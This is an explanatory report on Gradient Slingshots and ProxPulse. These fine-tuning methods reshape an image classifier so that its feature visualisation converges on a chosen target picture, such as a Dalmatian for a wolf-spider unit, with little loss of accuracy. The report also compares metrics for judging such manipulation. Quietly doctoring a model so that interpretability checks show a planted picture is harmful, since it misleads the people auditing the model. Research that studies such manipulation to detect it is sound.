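# How network width and depth affect steering an image classifier toward a chosen target image

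## Feature visualisation, network size and two ways to steer a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as cat, truck or ship. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Training on labelled pictures adjusts these weights, but nobody can easily tell from them what makes a given score rise. Researchers therefore use feature visualisation, in which a computer builds an image that makes one score as high as possible and the researchers then look at it.

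Feature visualisation assumes that the image it produces reflects what the network has learned. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that this assumption can fail. They trained existing networks further (fine-tuning) until the visualisation of one score resembled an unrelated picture chosen in advance. In the favourable cases, the networks still classified ordinary photographs almost as well as before. The result varied with the network's size, which here covers both width and depth.

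### From an image to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A convolutional layer scans this grid with small filters. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels with three colour values each. At each position, it multiplies the 75 numbers beneath it by 75 weights, sums the products and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. Repeating this across the picture gives a new grid, with high values wherever the picture matches the pattern in the filter's weights. A layer has many filters, and the grid each one produces is called a channel.

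A simple non-linear step follows the convolution, usually replacing negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The next convolutional layer scans all the channels of the previous one together. Filters in the first layer tend to pick out edges and colour contrasts, while filters in later layers tend to pick out larger structures such as eyes or letters. Finally, one or more fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turn the last channels into class scores.

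A unit is any single element of the network that computes a number in this way, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image. The output units produce the class scores, one for each class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten and a classifier for the ImageNet challenge, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000. A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

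### Width, depth and the number of weights

Depth is the number of layers with trainable weights, so pooling layers do not count. Width is the number of channels or units per layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which are 11 to 19 layers deep. Their convolutional layers start with 64 channels and double in stages to 512. The parameter count is the total number of weights and biases. People often use it as a rough measure of capacity, the range of functions a network can represent.

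Doubling a convolutional layer's width adds more parameters than adding a second layer of the same size. A layer with 3-by-3 filters has 9 weights for every pair of input and output channels. With 64 channels on each side, that makes 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. With 128 on each side, it makes 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456, four times as many, because there are twice as many filters and each spans twice as many input channels. Adding a second 64-channel layer adds only another 36,864 weights. Doubling the width of a whole network multiplies its weights by a little under four, because the weights in the first and last layers only double. The first layer always takes three colour values as input, and the last always produces one score per class.

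Published parameter counts follow the rule closely. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, widened a 40-layer network by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and reported 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters. At a fixed factor of 8, their networks of 16, 22 and 40 layers have 11.0, 17.2 and 35.7 million parameters, or about one million more for each added layer.

In the one controlled experiment on size and steering, Bareeva and colleagues trained sixteen VGG-style networks, one for each combination of four depths and four width factors. The width factor, which ranges from ×8 to ×64, is the number of channels in the first layer, and every later layer scales with it. The shallowest design has about 144,000 convolutional weights at ×8 and 9.2 million at ×64, a 64-fold increase. At a fixed width, the deepest design has at most 2.2 times as many weights as the shallowest. Comparing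 widths in this experiment therefore also means comparing very different parameter counts, which is much less true of comparing depths.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of either width or depth. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports that an 18-layer residual network grew more accurate as it grew wider, even when the number of weights stayed fixed. Adding depth can also reduce the number of weights. For example, Simonyan and Zisserman point out that three stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters cover the same 7-by-7 patch of the image as one layer of 7-by-7 filters, but use 27 weights per pair of channels instead of 49. Their 19-layer network has only 8% more parameters than their 11-layer one (144 million against 133 million), because most of the weights are in three fully connected layers that both networks have.

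### How feature visualisation works

Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, taking the method from work that Erhan and colleagues had published in 2009. The procedure runs as follows:

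1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every value in the image, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Each round replaces the image x with x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the unit's activation and η is the step size. This takes little computation. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a 2021 course project, produces a recognisable texture for one channel of a 19-layer VGG network in ten rounds, and the whole program runs in about a minute on a laptop.

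To visualise an output unit, researchers usually maximise the raw class score rather than the softmax probability. The probability of "cat" can rise simply because the scores for other classes fall, and Simonyan and colleagues found that images optimised for probability were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization* but were less sure why, and suggested that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

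The activation has many local peaks, and following the gradient leads to one of them, not necessarily the highest. The picture therefore depends on the unit, where the search starts and how it moves. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue classifiers, lists the architecture, weights, chosen layer and optimisation settings among the factors that shape the result, and advises against reading such images as faithful reconstructions of how a network decides. The dependence on the search path also makes manipulation possible. The search begins in noise, far from any photograph, so fine-tuning can in principle reshape the activation along the path while changing little about the network's responses to real pictures.

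The simplest form of the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a human. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to pooling and to filters that skip positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the problem. Two remedies are now common, and the steering experiments use both.

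The search can be run on an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry overall shapes to fine ones that carry grain, and the coefficients record how much of each wave the image contains. The search adjusts the coefficients and converts them back to pixels each time it runs the network. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image nearly always have similar values, which makes them awkward to adjust one by one, whereas the coefficients vary far more independently. When the frequencies are rescaled so that all carry equal energy, a step of a given size changes the broad shapes more than the grain. Using Fourier coefficients doesn't change which images are peaks of the activation, but the search may reach a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the Fourier form mainly speeds up the search or mainly changes where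 it ends. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) treats the Fourier method as standard and adds a constraint on the size of the coefficients.

The other remedy, transformation robustness, randomly disturbs the image before every step. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps, each time shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. Static that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after a small shift, so the process builds up structure that survives the disturbance. *SALVE* (2025) still uses a similar method, padding, shifting, scaling, rotating and cropping the image at each step.

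A target image also has to withstand the random transformations, which probably makes steering harder. Bareeva and colleagues used the Fourier form on both their VGG-style networks and their larger networks, but added random transformations only for the larger ones, so architecture alone does not explain differences between the two groups.

### Changing the weights and changing the image

"Steering a classifier toward a target" can mean two operations, and people often quote results about one as if they applied to the other.

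Steering a feature visualisation involves changing the network's weights. The researcher picks an output unit, such as the one for "cat", and a target image, such as a goldfish, then fine-tunes the network until the search for an image that strongly activates the cat unit ends near the goldfish. The training objective balances this aim against preserving the network's responses to ordinary images. The further the visualisation can move under that restriction, the more susceptible it is to manipulation and the less it can be trusted as evidence about the unit.

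Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had earlier fine-tuned classifiers similarly to alter a different kind of explanation, heatmaps that mark which pixels mattered for a decision. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class is correct, fell by around 2%. Because they altered the network rather than the pictures, the false heatmaps appeared across the whole validation set, the held-out photographs used for testing.

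The other operation keeps the weights fixed and changes an input image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to a photograph can make a network misclassify it. A targeted perturbation is a change of this kind that makes the network output a particular wrong class picked by the researcher. The altered photograph sometimes fools other networks too.

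A targeted perturbation works much like feature visualisation, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. Both can follow the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Visualisation starts from noise and can change the image freely, whereas a perturbation starts from a photograph and must stay close to it. Olah and colleagues remark that a visualisation without constraints ends up as something like an adversarial example, an input altered to mislead.

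The two methods require closeness to different images. When the weights change, the visualisation must come close to the target image, and the network must still be able to classify photographs. Researchers judge the visualisation's closeness with measures such as LPIPS, a perceptual distance between pictures. When the image changes, the altered image must stay close to the original, because the target is a class rather than a particular picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) expresses this closeness as a small value of ‖x − x̃‖, the distance between the original x and the altered version x̃.

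Network size also plays a different role in the two methods. Extra weights give fine-tuning more values to adjust, which is some reason to expect larger networks to accommodate a target image more easily. A targeted perturbation changes only the image, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values regardless of the network's size, so a network that is easy to steer with one method may be hard to steer with the other.

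When fine-tuning moves a classifier's feature visualisation toward a target image, how do the network's width and depth affect how closely the visualisation matches the target and how much accuracy the classifier loses?

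## How fine-tuning moves a feature visualisation to a target image

Most of the evidence on that question comes from a single fine-tuning method, Gradient Slingshots. Bareeva and colleagues posted it in January 2024, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The method works because the search for a visualisation depends only on the gradients at the images it passes through. If fine-tuning can make those gradients point towards the target image, the search will end there.

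### A hill with the target at its summit

Let q stand for the list of numbers that the search adjusts, which are usually Fourier coefficients, and let t stand for the same list for the target image. At every point along the search path, Bareeva and colleagues want the unit's activation to have the gradient

γ(t − q)

where γ (gamma) is a positive constant. The difference t − q is an arrow from the current image to the target, so a search that follows this gradient always heads the right way. The slope is steep far from the target and falls to zero on arrival.

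Integrating this gradient gives the shape that the activation must have:

h(q) = C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²

Here ‖t − q‖ is the straight-line distance to the target and C is a constant that sets the overall height. The shape is a smooth, round hill with the target at its summit. With only one coordinate, the derivative of −(γ/2)(t − q)² is γ(t − q), as required. (The published formula has a plus sign before the squared term, which would put the target at the bottom of a valley. The gradient that Bareeva and colleagues specify requires the minus sign.)

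If the activation took this shape everywhere, the unit would measure only closeness to the target, and the classifier would lose one of its classes. Bareeva and colleagues therefore reshape the activation only within a limited region, the tunnel. The slingshot zone is a ball around the average starting point of the search, and the landing zone is a ball around the target. The tunnel consists of every straight line from a point in the slingshot zone to a point in the landing zone. The activation should follow the hill inside the tunnel and stay unchanged outside it.

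This construction requires knowing roughly where the search will start. Standard visualisation software starts from random noise that averages zero, and in the Fourier form a list of zeros represents a uniform mid-grey picture. The images along the middle of the tunnel therefore show the target picture fading in from grey. Few training photographs look like these images, so the unit's response to them can change a good deal without affecting classification.

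The target end of the tunnel causes more difficulty because the target may itself be an ordinary photograph. Bareeva and colleagues steered the "wolf spider" unit of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, toward a photograph of a Dalmatian. Afterwards, a Dalmatian was the test photograph that activated the unit most strongly, although most of the other top-ranked photographs still fitted the spider class.

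### Why the search reaches the target

Bareeva and colleagues prove that on this hill the search always converges to the target. Each step adds ε times the gradient to the current point, where ε is the step size (η in the earlier formula):

q_new = q + εγ(t − q)

Subtracting both sides from t gives the gap that remains after the step:

t − q_new = (t − q) − εγ(t − q) = (1 − εγ)(t − q)

Each step thus multiplies the distance to the target by (1 − εγ). The lemma requires ε to be smaller than 1/γ, which puts this factor between 0 and 1. After n steps, the distance is (1 − εγ)ⁿ times the initial distance, so it shrinks toward zero as n grows.

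The search must also stay inside the tunnel, because outside it the gradient could point anywhere. Rearranging the update gives q_new = (1 − εγ)q + εγt, a weighted average of the current point q and the target t, so the new point lies on the straight line between them. Every point the search visits therefore lies on the line from its start to the target, which the tunnel contains by definition.

Suppose γ is 10 and ε is 0.05. Then εγ is 0.5, so each step halves the distance. After ten steps, 1/1,024 of it remains.

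In practice the search takes longer because Bareeva and colleagues clip the gradient, scaling it down to length 1 whenever it is longer. Clipping is a common precaution against unstable jumps. It keeps the gradient's direction but limits each step to a length of ε. On the hill, the gradient's length is γ times the distance to the target, so with γ = 10 clipping applies at any distance above 0.1. A search that starts 5 units away first covers 4.9 units in 98 steps of 0.05, then halves the remaining distance with each step. Getting to a thousandth of the original distance takes 103 steps instead of ten.

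The search still converges, but it now needs enough steps to cover the distance. In the experiment on sixteen networks, it had 700 steps of at most 0.1 units each, so it could move up to 70 units.

The lemma describes an ideal case. It assumes that:

- the activation matches the hill exactly throughout the tunnel;
- the search starts inside the slingshot zone;
- the search uses plain gradient ascent, with no random transformations.

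The last assumption matters because a shifted or rotated image generally falls outside the tunnel, where the proof does not constrain the gradient. The paper's experiments on larger networks used both random transformations and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each coordinate. Steering still worked in these experiments, but the lemma does not explain why.

Width and depth do not appear in the proof, but they matter for the first assumption because the network needs enough capacity to represent both the hill and its original behaviour.

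### The training objective

A real network can only approximate the reshaped function. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce both the error in the tunnel and the error on ordinary images.

The manipulation loss measures how far the unit's gradient is from the desired one:

L_M = average over sampled points q of ‖∇f(q) − γ(t − q)‖²

where ∇f(q) is the gradient of the unit's activation at q. Each fine-tuning step draws a new batch of random points from the tunnel, computes the gradient at each and compares it with the arrow to the target. Bareeva and colleagues liken this to physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to satisfy a differential equation. The difficulty is that training must work out how each weight affects a gradient, which means differentiating twice.

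They also offer a variant that compares heights instead of slopes. It averages the squared difference between the activation f(q) and the hill's intended height h(q) at that point. This loss contains no gradient with respect to the image, so training needs only the ordinary derivatives with respect to the weights. They used it for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of scanning with filters. Fine-tuning the transformers took one to five minutes, compared with one to five hours for the convolutional networks, though the amount of training data also differed.

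The variant worked less well on convolutional networks. The paper gives no reason, but one possibility is that a function can have nearly the right value everywhere and still have the wrong gradient, which is what the search follows. All sixteen networks in the size experiment used the gradient version.

The preservation loss compares the fine-tuned network with the original on ordinary images x:

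L_P = w · average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))² + (1 − w) · average of ‖g_new(x) − g_old(x)‖²

Here f is the activation of the chosen unit, and g is the list of activations for its whole layer. The weight w gives the chosen unit extra protection because the manipulation disturbs it most. It is typically 0.1 for a layer of ten units and 0.01 for a layer of a thousand. The other units in the layer seem to change little. In ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues visualised ten other output units and found almost no change, apart from some drift in the one for hammerhead sharks.

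Neither loss uses the correct labels. The preservation loss penalises changes to the network's scores, even on pictures that the network originally got wrong, so it protects accuracy only indirectly. Bareeva and colleagues computed this loss on the full training set for the small CIFAR-10 networks, but on pictures from only 64 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50. The accuracy figures for ResNet-50 therefore also reflect how well preservation carries over to the omitted classes.

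The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = α L_P + (1 − α) L_M

The trade-off weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the loss includes only preservation, so it doesn't push the network to change. Lowering α gives the manipulation more weight, until at α = 0 nothing in the loss preserves the classifier's behaviour. Sweeps over the values in between show how much accuracy the classifier loses as the visualisation gets closer to the target image.

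The same α can balance the two losses very differently in different networks, because the manipulation loss depends on γ and on distances in the search space, whereas the preservation loss depends on the size of the network's activations. Bareeva and colleagues tuned α by trial and settled on 0.01 for the sixteen CIFAR-10 networks, 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.995 for its 18-layer relative, ResNet-18. These values don't show that preservation mattered almost a hundred times more in ResNet-18 than in the CIFAR-10 networks.

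### A toy example in two dimensions

Bareeva and colleagues also tried the method on a problem simple enough to plot, in which each "image" is a point on a plane. The positive class has 512 points within 2 units of the origin, and the negative class has 512 points in a ring 4 to 5 units from it. A fully connected network with five hidden layers of 100 units learned to separate the two classes perfectly.

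Bareeva and colleagues chose to steer the unit that gives the probability of the positive class. They centred the slingshot zone on (15, −20) and the landing zone on the target, (20, −10), about 11 units away. Each zone has a radius of 4. The tunnel is well separated from the data, since every data point is within 5 units of the origin and the tunnel never comes closer to the origin than about 18 units.

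They fine-tuned the network on 50,000 points from the tunnel and used another 15,000 points scattered around the origin to preserve its existing behaviour. Fine-tuning left the activations of the training points largely unchanged but created a curved slope in the tunnel. A search that began in the slingshot zone climbed this slope to the target.

The slope cannot have matched the lemma's hill exactly. Bareeva and colleagues set γ to 0.025, which would make that hill rise by (0.025/2) × 125 ≈ 1.56 between the two centres, but the unit's output is a probability and cannot rise by more than 1. The search evidently works with some error in the shape, as long as the gradients still lead to the target.

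Real images are harder. In two dimensions, 50,000 samples cover the tunnel densely. A CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, so even millions of samples leave most of the tunnel unvisited, and the network has to fill in the right slope between samples. Real photographs may also lie much closer to the tunnel than the toy data did, particularly near the target. The toy experiment used only one network, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not the effect of width or depth.

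### ProxPulse, which builds a peak but no path

Some methods change a visualisation by adding components to the network, which alters its architecture, so they provide little evidence of how a given width or depth responds to fine-tuning. ProxPulse is a closer comparison because it uses fine-tuning. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced it a few months after Gradient Slingshots first appeared.

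ProxPulse raises a channel's activation in a small ball around the target image. At each training step, it estimates where in the ball the activation is lowest by moving a short way from the target in the direction that lowers the activation. It then adjusts the weights to raise the activation at that point. The loss is log(1 + C/‖f‖²), where ‖f‖ is the size of the channel's activation and C is a million, so it approaches zero only when the activation is very large. A second loss term, the cross-entropy between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks, keeps their class probabilities similar.

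Nanfack and colleagues want gradient ascent to reach the ball around the target image, but nothing in their loss connects that ball to the noise where the search starts. A high peak around the target does not help if the slope at the start leads elsewhere. Bareeva and colleagues raise this objection and use the tunnel to address it.

Bareeva and colleagues compared the two methods on the wolf spider unit of ResNet-50, with the Dalmatian photograph as the target. They ran ProxPulse with two values of its α, which is the weight on manipulation, unlike the α in their own method.

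| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | LPIPS distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.13% | 0.69 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.13% | 0.59 |
| ProxPulse, α = 0.00001 | 69.03% | 1.06 |
| ProxPulse, α = 0.1 | 58.51% | 0.70 |

Gradient Slingshots brought the visualisation somewhat closer to the target and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. ProxPulse lowered accuracy by at least seven points without bringing the visualisation any closer. The Gradient Slingshots result does not seem to depend on the choice of unit, since the visualisations of ten other output units steered toward the same photograph ended at LPIPS distances of 0.59 to 0.61.

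The comparison may still put ProxPulse at a disadvantage. The developers of the rival method ran it on the task their own method was designed for, which is moving one output unit toward one target image. They took most of the ProxPulse settings from the original paper, where Nanfack and colleagues steered every channel in a hidden layer at once toward a pair of target images.

ProxPulse reduced accuracy far less on that task. AlexNet, an early convolutional network with eight layers, started at 56.52%. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when Nanfack and colleagues manipulated the fifth convolutional layer and to 55.7% when they manipulated the fourth. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues had designed an earlier fine-tuning method, described in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, to change which real photographs activate a channel most. That method left AlexNet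 at 56.2% to 56.3%.

Applying ProxPulse to an early layer of a ResNet-50 with different starting weights reduced its accuracy from 80.3% to 79.62%. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.52% for the 201-layer DenseNet-201 and from 82.284% to 82.27% for the 152-layer ResNet-152. In the journal version of the paper, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) report an accuracy loss below 1% across these networks. The losses do not consistently rise or fall with depth, and the networks also differ in architecture, manipulated layer and target images.

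Nanfack and colleagues measured success by comparing the new visualisations with one another, so these small losses don't show that ProxPulse can reproduce a chosen picture. They used CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that can score how alike two images are. The average similarity between channels was 0.983 and 0.988 for the two AlexNet layers and 0.975 for ResNet-50, so nearly every channel in a layer ended up with much the same visualisation. The visualisations visibly resembled the targets, but the paper gives no measured distance between them.

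Fine-tuning can also change a hidden channel greatly while reducing accuracy only slightly. Nanfack and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they excited each channel, before and after fine-tuning, and computed a rank correlation that is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. It averaged 0.746 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, but −0.276 in the fourth and −0.377 in ResNet-50. In the two cases with negative averages, the channels no longer responded most strongly to the same photographs.

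ProxPulse is designed to change which photographs most excite a unit, as well as its synthetic visualisation. Gradient Slingshots is designed to keep the unit's responses to photographs intact. Bareeva and colleagues argue that if those responses change, the unit itself may have changed, not just the explanation of it. The rankings support this concern in the case of hidden channels, but their own comparison found no sign of the problem in the output unit. Both methods had an AUROC of 1.00 there, where AUROC is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image of its own class than to a random other image.

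Nanfack and colleagues also looked for where the network stored the manipulation. For one channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, they kept only the 30% of weights that contributed most to its responses to ordinary images. The channel's visualisation then looked much as it had before fine-tuning. For this channel, the manipulated visualisation seems to have depended mostly on weights that contributed little to its responses to ordinary images.

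## Measuring closeness to the target and damage to the classifier

Steering changes both the visualisation and the classifier, so an experiment has to measure both effects. Bareeva and colleagues use several measures for each, and different measures can favour different settings of the same network.

To measure closeness, researchers usually run the search from 100 random starting images, compare each resulting picture with the target, and report the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the result depends on the starting image, but not how much it would vary if they fine-tuned the same network again.

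### Mean squared error and SSIM

Mean squared error (MSE) compares two images one number at a time:

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of values in each image. If the values run from 0 to 1, identical images have an error of 0 and the largest possible error is 1.

MSE ignores how neighbouring pixels fit together. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel swaps every black and white pixel, so the error is 1, although the two patterns look the same. Replacing the stripes with plain grey gives an error of only 0.25. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point to a similar problem with blur, which changes an image's appearance a lot but adds little pixel error.

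MSE can therefore reward a visualisation for being featureless. Writing μ for an image's mean, σ² for its variance and σxy for the covariance of the two images, the error is

MSE = (μx − μy)² + σx² + σy² − 2σxy

Suppose the target and another picture are unrelated, with the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.25 each and no covariance. The mean squared error between them is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Replacing the other picture with flat grey of the same mean removes its variance and halves the error, even though the grey picture shows nothing of the target.

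The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For each window,

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The means, variances and covariance now refer to the window, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical images score 1. The formula can give negative values, although Bareeva and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. The shifted stripes, for instance, score close to −1.

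Feature visualisations are often grainy, and fine grain can sharply lower an SSIM score. *SNIC* (2025), a study of camera noise, compared pairs of noisy photographs. It reports SSIM values near 0 at high light-sensitivity settings, because the noise dominated the statistics of each window.

Flat areas raise SSIM, because a window that is equally bright and featureless in both images scores 1. *PredRA* (2026), a study of medical image translation, describes a case in which blank padding filled 43.75% of the canvas. Cropping out the padding lowered SSIM by 0.17, although the error within the head was unchanged.

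### LPIPS

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Bareeva and colleagues use the version built on AlexNet. It passes both images through the network, takes the activations of five layers, and rescales the list of channel values at each position to length 1. It then computes

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(y))‖²

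Here aₗₚ is the rescaled list at position p of layer l, and Pₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel's difference by its weight in wₗ.

Zhang and colleagues fitted those weights to human judgements. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Even before fitting, AlexNet's activations matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel error, 63.1% for SSIM and 50% for guessing. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so there was limited room for improvement.

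Steering differs from the task in that study, where the patches were distorted copies of one photograph and Zhang and colleagues kept them small to reduce the influence of image content. A steered visualisation may contain the right object in the wrong place, or only the target's texture. LPIPS also compares activations position by position. Google Research's *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?* points out that this assumes the two images line up, which may not hold after a shift or rotation. *Morphology-Aware Implicit Super-Resolution Network for Pathological Images* (2026) uses a shift-tolerant version that tries a set of small shifts and keeps the lowest distance.

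The closest test to the steering task comes from work on image generators. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *CLPIPS*, had 20 people write prompts to reproduce target images and then rank their attempts by similarity to the target. They cite their earlier finding that existing measures, such as LPIPS and CLIP, agree only moderately with human rankings. They suggest this is partly because LPIPS gives a single score, whereas one person may care most about colour and another about composition.

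LPIPS is harder to interpret on small images like CIFAR-10's. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so a 32-pixel image shrinks to a 7-by-7 grid after the first layer and to a single position by the third. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that edge effects biased LPIPS on images of this size, and enlarges them to 224 pixels before computing it. Bareeva and colleagues name the network they used for LPIPS but do not mention enlarging the images.

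Image size and the scale of pixel values also affect LPIPS. *JLD* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, rescored a standard set of distorted photographs at two sizes. The rank correlation between AlexNet-based LPIPS and human scores fell from 0.824 to 0.697 when the shorter side went from 256 to 512 pixels. The correlation for PSNR, a rescaled form of MSE, stayed at about 0.71, so at the larger size LPIPS matched human scores no better than pixel error did. The test did not include images as small as CIFAR-10's, but it shows that the reliability of LPIPS depends on image size. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026) warns that a common evaluation program gives LPIPS pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of the required −1 to 1, which makes every distance look smaller.

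*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that small, deliberate changes to an image can also distort LPIPS scores. This is probably a minor concern here, because the fine-tuning objective doesn't include LPIPS and so doesn't train the network to exploit its weaknesses.

### CLIP similarity and CLIP alignment

CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

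CLIP similarity = E(x) · E(y) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(y)‖)

where E(x) is the embedding of image x. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. The measure mostly reflects what a picture shows, so two photographs of Dalmatians in different poses can score highly. For the same reason, it can miss small objects and fine spatial detail, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) cautions.

CLIP also embeds captions in the same space as images, so the same formula can compare an image with a caption. Bareeva and colleagues call the resulting score alignment. For the wolf spider unit of ResNet-50, they compare each visualisation with "an image of a dalmatian" (the target label) and "an image of a wolf spider" (the true label). After steering, alignment with the target label rose from 0.23 to 0.31, and alignment with the true label fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

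Alignment scores fall within a narrow range, so small gaps between them mean little. *Coherence-Oriented Dream Scene Visualisation* (2026) describes one set of generated pictures with an alignment score of 0.263 and a rating of 2.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text, and another with an alignment score of 0.231 and a rating of 4.25. Alignment also doesn't measure similarity to the particular target photograph, so any convincing picture of a Dalmatian would score well.

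One of Bareeva and colleagues' smaller experiments shows why a single measure of closeness is not enough. They steered the cat unit of VGG-9, a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, toward an image of the word "FAKE". Lowering the trade-off weight α from 0.5 to 0.005 barely changed LPIPS, which went from 0.09 to 0.08, but raised SSIM from 0.19 to 0.51. Alignment with "an image of the word fake" rose from 0.24, no higher than before fine-tuning, to 0.30. The word was probably recognisable only at α = 0.005.

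### Accuracy and AUROC

Very small changes in test accuracy may be noise. For example, VGG-9 scored 86.33% before fine-tuning and 87.20% after fine-tuning at α = 0.8, which barely changed the visualisation.

Accuracy is a poor measure of damage to the steered unit when there are many classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If ResNet-50 stopped recognising wolf spiders but was otherwise unaffected, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a CIFAR-10 classifier stopped recognising one of its ten classes, its accuracy could fall by up to 10 points. The same fall in accuracy can therefore reflect very different damage on the two datasets.

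AUROC measures the steered unit directly:

AUROC = P(f(x⁺) > f(x⁻))

Here f is the unit's activation, x⁺ is a random image of the unit's own class, and x⁻ is a random image of any other class. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

AUROC depends only on how one unit ranks the images, while classification requires comparing different units' scores on each image. Suppose fine-tuning added 100 to the wolf spider score of every photograph. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the network would classify nearly every photograph as a wolf spider, and accuracy would drop to about 0.1%.

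A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors when a class is rare. At an AUROC of 0.97, the average wolf spider photograph ranks below 3% of the 49,950 photographs from other classes, or about 1,500. An AUROC reported as 1.00 may be 0.995 rounded up, in which case about 250 of those photographs would rank above the average wolf spider photograph.

### The top 100 photographs and the other units

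Bareeva and colleagues also compare the 100 test photographs that activate the unit most strongly before and after fine-tuning. For ResNet-50, the overlap between the two lists was 0.56. In the 2024 version of the paper, they calculated overlap as a Jaccard coefficient, the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 0.56 is also a Jaccard coefficient, the lists share 72 photographs, since 72/(200 − 72) ≈ 0.56.

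The validation set has only 50 wolf spiders, so at least half of each top-100 list must show something else. Small changes in activation could easily reshuffle those places, so losing 28 of the 100 images may be less serious than it sounds. In the 2024 experiments, the overlap for the cat unit of a CIFAR-10 network was 0.30, or about 46 shared images. That test set has 1,000 cats, so a list could lose more than half of its images and still contain only cats. The overlap is more useful if one also looks at the photographs. For example, neither accuracy nor AUROC would have revealed the Dalmatian at the top of ResNet-50's list.

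Fine-tuning can also disturb units that nobody meant to steer, as happened with ResNet-50's hammerhead shark unit. To measure this, Bareeva and colleagues took a reference visualisation for each of the ten other units and compared it with 100 visualisations made before steering and 100 made after. For nine of the units, the average CLIP similarity changed by no more than 0.03. For the hammerhead shark unit, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.82, and the standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Its average MSE barely changed (0.17 before and 0.16 after), so measuring pixel error alone would not have revealed the drift.

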